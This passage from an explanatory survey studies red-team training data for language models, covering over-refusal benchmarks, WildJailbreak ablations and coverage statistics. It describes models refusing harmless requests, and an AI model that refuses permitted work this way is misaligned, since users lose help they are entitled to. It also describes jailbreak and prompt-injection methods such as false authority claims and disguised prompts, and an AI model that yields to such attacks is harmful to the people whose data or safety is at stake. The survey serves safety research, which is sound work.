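The training is still worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than 200 wrongful refusals, which is true of real help with a biological weapon but not of an offensive joke. The ratio also improves where harmful requests are more common. If 10% of the requests to a specialised service were harmful, the same training would cause only 1.8 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. A developer could also try to confine the extra refusals to the dangerous subject. If the 50 harmful answers all concerned virology and the extra refusals affected 1% of 20,000 harmless virology questions, there would be four wrongful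 refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

Counting 50 answers as prevented may be too generous, though, because attackers can try again. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. At 5%, the chance is still 64%. People who are wrongly refused can also rephrase, but they may not know they need to. Some refusals do harm themselves, since a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is fatal may be trying to prevent an overdose.

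The extra refusals also affect some users more than others. A rise of one percentage point probably means that people who work near dangerous subjects get refusals constantly while everyone else notices nothing.

### Early work on exaggerated safety

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that models such as LLaMA became substantially safer when safety examples made up just 3% of the fine-tuning data, or a few hundred demonstrations. The models showed no significant loss of capability or helpfulness on standard tests. With too much safety training, however, they refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones, a behavior the team called exaggerated safety.

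XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in the same year, became the standard test for it. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 that are unsafe. A model should explain how to kill a computer process, for example, but not how to kill a person. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, so it is now of little use for comparing the best models.

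OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts in full. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a small released part of it, with 150 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 150 toxic prompts for each of 26 models. In this version, a program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases. If a model explains why something is dangerous without apologising or saying it can't help, the program will probably count the response as an answer.

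### The four parts of WildJailbreak

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced the WildJailbreak dataset in 2024. It has about 262,000 prompts with responses, and roughly half of the prompts are harmless. The table applies the dataset's structure to the address case.

| Part | Prompts | Version of the address case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | A request for a private person's home address | Refusal with an explanation |
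| Direct harmless | 50,050 | A request for the town hall's address | Answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | The home address, with a false claim to be an official | The refusal from the direct version |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | The town hall's address, with the same claim | Answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 risk categories, and the harmless ones either share keywords with unsafe prompts or discuss sensitive topics innocently. The team then used the tactics it had mined from chat logs to disguise both harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.

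Adversarial harmless prompts disguise a harmless request, such as one for a town hall's address, the way an attack disguises a harmful one. People seldom write such prompts, but they are useful in training. If every disguised prompt in the dataset led to a refusal, the disguise would predict refusal as reliably as harm does. A model trained on that dataset might refuse a novelist's long, elaborate scenario because attacks often look like that.

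### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 examples from each part. The table shows how often each model answered harmful prompts or refused harmless ones, so lower is better in every column. The direct harmful prompts come from HarmBench and the direct harmless ones from XSTest. The adversarial prompts are held-out examples from WildJailbreak, and the last column covers attack templates that people wrote independently of that dataset.

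| Safety data added | Direct harmful answered | Direct harmless refused | Adversarial harmful answered | Adversarial harmless refused | Outside templates answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 7.6% | 67.7% | 0.4% | 27.3% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
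| Both direct parts | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Direct harmful | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 49.3% |
| Both adversarial parts | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

The harmless data has its largest effect on adversarial prompts. A model trained on the two harmful parts of the dataset refused 136 of 250 adversarial harmless prompts (54.4%), while a model trained on all four parts refused only 4. However, the second model gave harmful answers to 34 of the 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, compared with 4 for the first.

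The harmless data made much less difference on XSTest. The model trained on both harmful parts refused 25 harmless prompts, compared with 22 for the model trained on all four parts and 21 for the one with no safety data, though the paper describes the first model as performing poorly there. The 300,000 general examples were apparently the main reason the model stayed willing to answer direct questions. They had no comparable effect on disguised questions, probably because few of the examples looked like attacks.

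Direct and adversarial data can't replace each other. After training on only the direct parts, the model still answered 57.5% of adversarial harmful prompts. After training on only the adversarial parts, it answered 20.8% of direct harmful prompts, even though these have no disguise. The safety data in that case contained no undisguised requests.

Harmless prompts also seem to have made the models safer against the outside templates. Adding the harmless data cut the share of attacks that the model answered from 36.7% to 14.0% when it was trained on both kinds of harmful data, and from 44.3% to 16.0% when it was trained on only adversarial data. A model that can't rely on how an attack looks has to work out what the user is asking for, and that may carry over better to attacks that look different. However, the mixes with harmless data may have contained more examples, which could also explain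 the drop.

Training on the older public data reduced successful attacks with the outside templates but had little or no effect on the other harmful prompts. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because much of the data consisted of preference pairs, in which even the better response can be a poor example.

To test dataset size, the team mixed varying amounts of WildJailbreak with 150,000 general examples and averaged the models' success at not answering harmful prompts and not refusing harmless ones. As few as 2,000 safety examples helped a lot, but raising the average above 95% took up to 60,000, or 29% of the mixture, compared with 3% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible, since a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests, while disguised requests need many more. A large amount of safety data also need not cause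 exaggerated safety if the dataset contains enough harmless prompts of the right kinds.

### Matching the harmless prompts to the attacks

Harmless data works best when it resembles the particular attacks in the dataset. Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 version described above on the same attacks, adding either about 22,000 general examples or 248 of their harmless rewrites.

| Test | Before training | Attacks and 22,000 general examples | Attacks and 248 rewrites |
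|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Difficult harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 rewrites clearly led to less over-refusal than the general examples, though with some loss of safety. The paper's text describes the refusal rates as lower than before training, but its results show them higher on every harmless test for this model. The comparison with general data may also make the rewrites look better than they are. A model that refuses nearly all school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions has gone badly wrong, and nothing like that happened to the WildJailbreak models. The paper also counted refusals with a keyword search, which could have introduced smaller errors.

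Making the rewrites takes little work because each one starts from an existing attack. Xue and colleagues kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it, and tried again otherwise. This filters out requests that are still harmful, but it also filters out harmless ones that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, which are probably some of the most useful for teaching a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

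Rewriting a prompt can't help when a legitimate user and an attacker would send exactly the same text, as can happen with security testing. Training the model on one copy with a refusal and another with an answer would only teach it to refuse sometimes and answer at other times, so the developer has to choose a rule or verify who is asking.

### How the wording of refusals matters

Rewording the refusals in the training data can also reduce over-refusal, without any new prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a reason. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, varying only the wording of the refusals.

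Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on both the statement and the reason. It answered 60% when the statement came at the end instead of the beginning, and 71% when trained on the reason alone. It answered 80% when the reasons named what was wrong with the specific request instead of calling it "this type of query". In one example, the model trained on both parts declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

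A likely explanation is that the same apology can follow any harmful prompt, so the model can learn to produce it from a few suspicious words. A specific reason depends on what the user wants to do, and a model would struggle to find one for refusing a harmless request about a balloon. The loss of safety was small. The share of harmful requests that the model answered stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on the smaller MaliciousInstruct. On four tests that included disguised attacks, the average harmful rate was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with both the apology and reasons.

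These models are small and had very little training, and even with the most specific reasons, Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer a fifth of XSTest's harmless prompts. The result is still useful to anyone writing corrections, because it is evidence against using the same refusal for every red-team prompt.

### Latent adversarial training and the cost of refusing everything

Latent adversarial training goes further than adversarial prompts by changing the model's internal activations to push it towards a harmful answer, then training it to behave well anyway. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with its own method, in which a model attacks itself during training and loses reward for refusing harmless prompts.

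Latent adversarial training removed nearly all harmful answers, but it also cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 0.924 to 0.004 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.948 to 0.552. After the team's method, compliance was 0.948 for Llama and 0.964 for Qwen, slightly higher than before training. Both remained less safe than the models that refused almost everything.

Different settings might have avoided the collapse on Llama, and researchers do not always tune a rival method as carefully as their own. But attack success rate alone would have made the broken model look like the best one, even though it would be useless as an assistant.

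The same study gives some evidence that reasoning before answering helps. After self-play, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts without written reasoning and 93.6% with it. The version with reasoning had also trained on additional helpful examples, which probably account for some of the difference. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were much closer, at 94.8% without reasoning and 96.9% with it.

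### Leading models and tests of both errors

Single attacks rarely succeed against the leading models of late 2026. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A model that refused everything would score 0% on all of these measures, so they don't show whether a model also refuses harmless prompts.

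Newer tests therefore count both errors, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Scale Labs publishes results for FORTRESS, which pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal. Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on December 1 that combines the two in one number (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index draws on five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

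Suppose the index gave a weight of two thirds to refusing harmful requests and one third to answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score about 93. Training that raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by five percentage points and lowered the answer rate on harmless ones by one point would raise the score by three points, so the 200-to-1 trade would improve a model's score.

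This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the harmless requests in the index cover the same subjects as the harmful ones and are not a sample of everything people ask. If such requests make up 1% of harmless traffic and the model treats the rest as before, refusing one percentage point more of them adds about 100 refusals per million requests, or two for each of the 50 harmful answers prevented. Artificial Analysis also limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, where a heavy weight on refusal is easiest to defend.

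The scores can reflect separate safety filters as well as safety training. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include such filters, but runs open-weight models without them. The index also leaves out areas where the right response depends heavily on context, such as data privacy, so it would not cover the request for a home address.

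## What coverage means and how it is measured

Training data can have gaps like the one in the Safety Index. A dataset may include every category on one list of harms but no examples of a failure that the list omits. Coverage is the share of a stated space of possible failures that a dataset represents. If the space is a set of categories $\mathcal{C}$, and a category needs at least $k$ examples in the dataset $D$ to count,

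$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{\text{number of categories in } \mathcal{C} \text{ with at least } k \text{ examples in } D}{\text{number of categories in } \mathcal{C}}$$

Someone has to choose both $\mathcal{C}$ and $k$, and either choice can completely change the result.

### The axes of coverage

Red-team prompts can differ in at least six ways.

| Axis | What varies | A variation on the address case |
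|---|---|---|
| Harm topic | What the user asks for | Medical records instead of a home address |
| Tactic | How the user words or frames the request | A claim to be a relative instead of an official |
| Language | The language of the conversation | The same request in Swahili |
| Number of turns | How many messages the attack takes | The user builds up the claim over several messages |
| Modality | Text, images or sound | A photograph of an official-looking letter |
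| Tool use | What the model can read or do outside the chat | The assistant can search a customer database |

WildJailbreak covers all 13 of its own risk categories and draws on thousands of tactics. But it consists of single text prompts with responses, so it doesn't cover attacks that span several turns, use images or target a model that uses tools. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data contains longer conversations but few tactics. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports 66 clusters of tactics in 500 HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 510 clusters in 666 jailbreak templates. A gap on one axis can have serious effects. Anthropic has linked some of Claude 4's failures to missing tool-use data.

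The number of combinations grows quickly. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 safety policies with eight languages, which makes 112 cells. Combining each cell with the 5,688 clusters of tactics that WildTeaming mined from chat logs would make 637,056 cells.

People also combine tactics. The 5,688 clusters form $5{,}688 \times 5{,}687 / 2$, or about 16.2 million, possible pairs and about 30.7 billion possible combinations of three. WildJailbreak has 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts. If each prompt combined six tactics, about the average in the chat logs, it would contain 15 pairs, and the whole set would cover at most 1.24 million pairs, or less than 8%.

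A developer probably doesn't need every pair, because many pairs will make a model fail for the same reason that one of their tactics does alone. But nobody knows in advance which pairs those are. The number of pairs also depends on the similarity threshold used to group the tactics, since a looser threshold would have produced fewer clusters.

### Comparing wording and meaning

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a dataset repeat each other's wording. It compares each prompt $x_i$ with all the others and averages the results:

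$$\text{Self-BLEU}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\, D\setminus\{x_i\}\big), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the prompt's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the other prompts, and $b$ lowers the score of very short prompts. A low score means varied wording. Hu and colleagues use a simpler test. They count a successful prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier successful prompt, measured on two-word sequences, is below one third.

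Both tests can wrongly flag different requests as copies. "What is the home address of this nurse" and "What is the office address of this clinic" share four of their seven two-word sequences, although a model should refuse the first and answer the second. Both tests also miss paraphrases because they compare wording.

To compare meaning, developers usually take the average cosine similarity between the embeddings $e_i$ of all pairs of prompts:

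$$\text{Sim}(D) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This average can hide repetition. Suppose 50 prompts are copies of one template, 50 are copies of another, and the two templates have a similarity of zero. The average similarity is 0.495. A set of 100 different prompts, each with a similarity of 0.495 to every other, has the same average. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, a study of attacks on AI agents, also report the Vendi score, which does separate these two cases:

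$$\text{Vendi}(D) = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by $N$. The score is roughly the number of distinct prompts. It ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to $N$, when they have nothing in common. It is 2 for the two templates and about 20 for the 100 different prompts.

Neither embedding measure distinguishes a new tactic from a new topic. Against Vicuna-7B, successful attacks from WildTeaming and PAIR had nearly the same average similarity (0.527 and 0.530), but WildTeaming's contained 55 clusters of tactics and PAIR's only 27. AutoDAN's attacks were near-copies, with an average similarity of 0.969, yet they contained 36 clusters, more than PAIR's.

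A developer can also use embeddings to compare a dataset with real traffic. Kaur (2026) found in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that prompts from the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to 9,089 real chatbot queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the tests are from real attacks.

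### Counting clusters and filled cells

Coverage can also be measured by grouping the prompts into clusters and counting the clusters. Hu and colleagues take 1,000 successful prompts for each policy and language, cluster them by topic, and average the number of clusters. A simple count gives a cluster with one prompt the same weight as a cluster with 900. The count also usually rises with sample size, so comparisons are fair only between datasets of equal size.

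Large clusters also make a test less precise than its number of prompts suggests. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, in which $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 1,000 prompts from 40 templates and a correlation of only 0.1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 294. The correction concerns how precisely a test measures a failure rate, not how much a model learns from the same prompts.

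Filled grid cells measure coverage more directly. With $P$ policies, $L$ languages and $x_{p,l}$ distinct successful prompts in a cell, Hu and colleagues define

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_{p,l} > N]$$

The attacker gets 10,000 attempts per cell, and $N$ is 1,000. If 5% of the attempts in every cell produced distinct successes, each cell would have 500 successes and coverage would be zero. At 11%, coverage would be 100%. The threshold makes the measure useful for comparing unsafe models, but someone building a training set would want to know about the 500 successes in each cell.

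Hu and colleagues also point out that an attacker can fill more cells by relying on a few effective tactics and topics, which makes the prompts less varied. They suggest putting variety first when the prompts are for safety fine-tuning.

Damianakis and Psounis count a category of prompt injection as covered after a single successful attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or web page. The paper's taxonomy divides these attacks into 34 techniques. The table shows results for four ways of attacking the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. CtH trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner reuses a library of strategies. AutoPI has one mode that tries every technique in the taxonomy and another that keeps improving one starting attack.

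| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques with a success, of 34 | The same, with 98 successes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, improving one attack | 68.2% | 20 | Not reported |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used fewer techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority, so a developer who trained only on those successes would have almost no examples of attacks without one.

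AutoPI's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5 when the two are compared at equal numbers of successes. AutoPI also generates its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them, which could inflate its score. To check for this, they compared embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied on scenarios that a standard template failed to break. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's when measured with one embedding model and more varied when measured with another.

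*ASPIRE* (2026) found a similar conflict between success and variety. The system it describes measures coverage of an agent's weaknesses by harmful consequence, injection mechanism, environment and tool. Damianakis and Psounis report that when its search only built on known successes, it had a 45.5% success rate and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, it had a 40.0% success rate and found 81.

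A serious weakness may go undetected even in a filled cell. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36%, so the general attacker had not found everything that technique could do.

### Finding several attacks on the same request

The comparison of WildTeaming with PAIR on several dissimilar attacks per request used a measure that can be written as a formula. Let $\text{ASR}_c^{@i}$ be the share of requests for which the method finds at least $i$ such attacks in $c$ attempts. The measure averages this over $i$:

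$$\text{ASR}_c^{\times n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_c^{@i}$$

The researchers set $c = 30$ and $n = 5$ and counted two attacks as distinct if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. A method that always finds one attack but never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN scored between 19.4% and 20.0% on four open models, although its ordinary success rate was about 90%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the ordinary success rate could hide the same weakness on current models.

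The measure is calculated separately for each request, so an attacker that used the same five tactics on every request could get a perfect score. An attacker would also get credit for five attacks that used the same tactic with very different wording.

### Estimating what an attacker has left to find

A developer may want to know how many kinds of attack the sample has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011). Their estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

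$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a generator has produced 2,000 successful attacks, and 150 of them are alone in their clusters. The estimate is 150/2,000, so about 7.5% of the same generator's next successes should be of a new kind.

This works because the next attack is comparable to one removed at random from the 2,000. The removed attack has a 7.5% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case the other 1,999 include no example of that kind. The next attack therefore has about a 7.5% chance of being a kind not found among the 2,000.

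The estimate is fairly reliable at this sample size. Its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017). A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 2,000 independent attacks, there is less than a 5% chance that the true probability of a new kind is more than four percentage points above its average over all such samples.

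Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods from ecology to fuzzing, a form of software testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme also estimates the total number of kinds with a formula called Chao1, which uses the number of kinds seen exactly twice, $f_2$:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If the 2,000 attacks fall into $S = 400$ clusters and 60 clusters contain exactly two attacks, the formula gives about 187 unseen clusters. The attacks would then cover only 68% of the kinds the generator can produce, even though 92.5% of its next successful attacks should belong to a kind already seen. Most of the unseen kinds would be rare.

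Estimates of the total can be quite inaccurate. Twelve hours into one of Böhme's tests, the Chao1 estimate of how many paths through the program the fuzzer could reach was about 6,370. After a week, it was 5,408. The formulas assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, but the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. Attacker models that learn from their successes break the same assumption.

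Removing duplicates also makes the Good–Turing estimate invalid. If a developer keeps only one attack from each cluster, the estimated share of unseen attacks rises to 100%. The developer needs to count the attacks in each cluster before deleting any.

The 7.5% estimate doesn't apply to a different attacker. A kind of attack the generator never produces can't affect $f_1$ or $n$, so the estimate is the same whether the model resists every such attack or fails on all of them. Böhme limits all statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* makes a separate estimate for each source. Sources can differ a lot, as the small overlap between the tactics in WildTeaming's two chat logs suggests.

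### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Jones and colleagues estimated how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger sample would be. A model's responses vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on another try. They therefore measured each prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour, and converted it to a score:

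$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

Here $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The relationship comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations. The team fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended the line to larger values of $n$.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.0003 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.018, so $-\log p$ falls from about 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.14, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.37. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failure, but would have good reason to expect one as the number of prompts grows.

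Most of the tests measured the probability that Claude models from 2024 would give a specific piece of information about making a dangerous substance. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

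The forecasts can also help a red team decide which attacker model to use. They were right 63% of the time about whether a cheap attacker or a better but more expensive one would find the more dangerous prompt, compared with 54% for always picking the same one. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source and did not test attackers who adapt to the model. Like the Good–Turing estimate, their method gives no basis for forecasting one attacker's results from another's sample.

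### Where gaps come from

A harm missing from the taxonomy may get no prompts at all. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argue that coverage is a design decision, because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. They also ran 22,500 attacks with 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk very broadly or very specifically than when the description was in between. This is only indirect evidence about coverage, because the team did not measure how many kinds of failure each version found.

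More detailed taxonomies can help expose model failures, but people agree less about the finer categories. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Google built a three-level taxonomy. Reviewers reached at least 90% agreement on the top two levels, but experts disagreed significantly about the third. Prompts based on all three levels made models fail significantly more often than those based on two.

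An attacker model can leave gaps in coverage by refusing to write some prompts or by repeating itself. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to write about the worst harms, which leaves the fewest examples of the harms where a failure would matter most. Jones and colleagues avoided this by using a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. Repetition is harder to prevent. ReverseGen's novelty score compares an attacker's new prompts with the instructions it was trained on, and a separate score measures how similar the new prompts are to each other.

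| Target | Attacker | Novelty after warm-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Similarity among new prompts, warm-up to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | OpenLLaMA-3B | 46.00 | 53.25 | 64.91 | 73.57 | 0.429 to 0.535 |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 35.37 | 55.79 | 47.79 | 46.19 | 0.390 to 0.386 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OpenLLaMA-3B | 46.00 | 35.47 | 12.79 | 34.24 | 0.429 to 0.288 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B | 35.37 | 27.56 | 6.68 | 2.35 | 0.390 to 0.201 |

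When Llama-2-7B attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, novelty fell from 35.37 to 2.35 as the success rate rose from 0.47% to 8.47%. The attacker may have drifted towards familiar wording because it had very few successes to learn from. But OpenLLaMA-3B started with the same success rate against the same target, and its novelty recovered in the third round while its success rate reached 10.44%. Against Vicuna, where successes were plentiful, both attackers ended with higher novelty than they started with. Only one run was reported for each pairing, so chance could explain some of these differences.

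The two scores often disagree. The new prompts became less similar to each other in the run where novelty collapsed, and more similar in the run where it rose most. Both scores compare the words in the prompts without regard to order, so neither shows whether the prompts cause different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues define novelty as an average similarity but treat higher values as better, so it isn't clear exactly how they calculated it.

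Classifiers used to judge whether content is unsafe can miss a kind of harm. Rashid and colleagues checked their results with three such classifiers, called guard models, but had to leave out medical advice because the guard models had no suitable category for it. If a developer used one of these models to select training prompts, it would probably not flag dangerous medical advice as a failure, and few prompts about it would enter the dataset. The developer might then conclude that the target model had no problem with medical advice.

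**Attacks specific to one target.** Testing every prompt on a large or proprietary model is expensive, so Hu and colleagues first try their prompts on a small model, Llama-3 8B. They sample five responses to each prompt and keep the prompt only if all five are harmful. A prompt that produces a harmful response half the time has a 3% chance of passing this filter, and one that does so a tenth of the time has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The filter also discards any prompt that never works on the small model, even if it would work on the larger model every time.

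## Whether correcting known failures corrects unknown ones

No red-team dataset covers every failure, so a developer who trains on one depends on the fourth premise of the argument for red-team data, that correcting the failures in the dataset also corrects similar ones outside it. The evidence for this premise is mixed. In some experiments, corrections spread to situations that look very different from the training data, while in others a model keeps failing in situations much like thousands it has trained on.

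### What a single correction can teach

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse to give an address to someone who falsely claims to be an official. The model could learn at least three different things from this.

A model trained to refuse a request for private information that relies on an unverified claim of authority could learn to refuse only that request and close rewordings of it. It could also learn not to treat any unverified claim of authority as permission to disclose private information. Or it could learn the reason behind the rule, which is that disclosing private information can hurt the person it concerns, and apply it even when the requester makes no claim about who they are.

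| What the model learned | A new case it should handle | A new case it may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The same claim, about a different person's address | A false claim to be a doctor, made to get medical records |
| The failure mode | The false claim to be a doctor | An agent finds medical records in a company's files and could use them to put pressure on someone |
| The reason | The agent with the medical records | A case where the model misjudges what would hurt someone |

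The training loss can't distinguish between these lessons, because all three lead to the same refusal on the training prompt. To find out which one the model learned, a developer has to test it on prompts that differ from the training data. Such a test measures how far the behaviour spread and gives only indirect evidence of why it spread.

How far it spreads matters a lot for the overall failure rate. Let $c$ be the share of ordinary failures that come from failure modes in the dataset, $f$ the fraction of those failures that training removes, and $s$ the fraction that it removes among all the others. Training then changes the failure rate from $r$ to

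$$r' = r\,\big[1 - cf - (1-c)s\big]$$

In the earlier example, with $r$ at 10 in 100,000, $c = 0.6$ and $f = 0.9$, the rate fell only to 4.6 because training on the known failures didn't correct any others. If it also corrected half of the others, the rate would fall to 2.6. If it corrects none of them, the rate can't fall below 4, however thoroughly the developer trains on the known failures.

### An early attempt at near-perfect reliability

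In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a system that would almost never fail, even under attack. The system had to add one sentence to a story without injuring any of the characters, with injury serving as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, a classifier, rejected those that described injuries. Only the classifier was adversarially trained. It had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the paper's numerical results are now mainly of historical interest.

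The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, about 10% of them with injuries. The team then added three kinds of attack, one after another:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they considered injurious but the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 more.

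The team removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added, so all the classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes per success to break the first classifier and 26 to break the last. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Training on the handwritten and paraphrased attacks also slowed down contractors who used the tool, so some of the benefit carried over from one kind of attack to another. But a contractor with the tool could still expect about 18 successes in an eight-hour day against the last classifier, down from about 37 against the first.

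The result on ordinary text was less encouraging. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, too few for the test to detect even a halving of the true miss rate. Misses were rare because the team had set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

A few months later, Redwood Research published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which the team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One researcher had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set. The team suspected that much of the measured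 improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the classifier had learned something closer to those particular attacks than to the failure mode.

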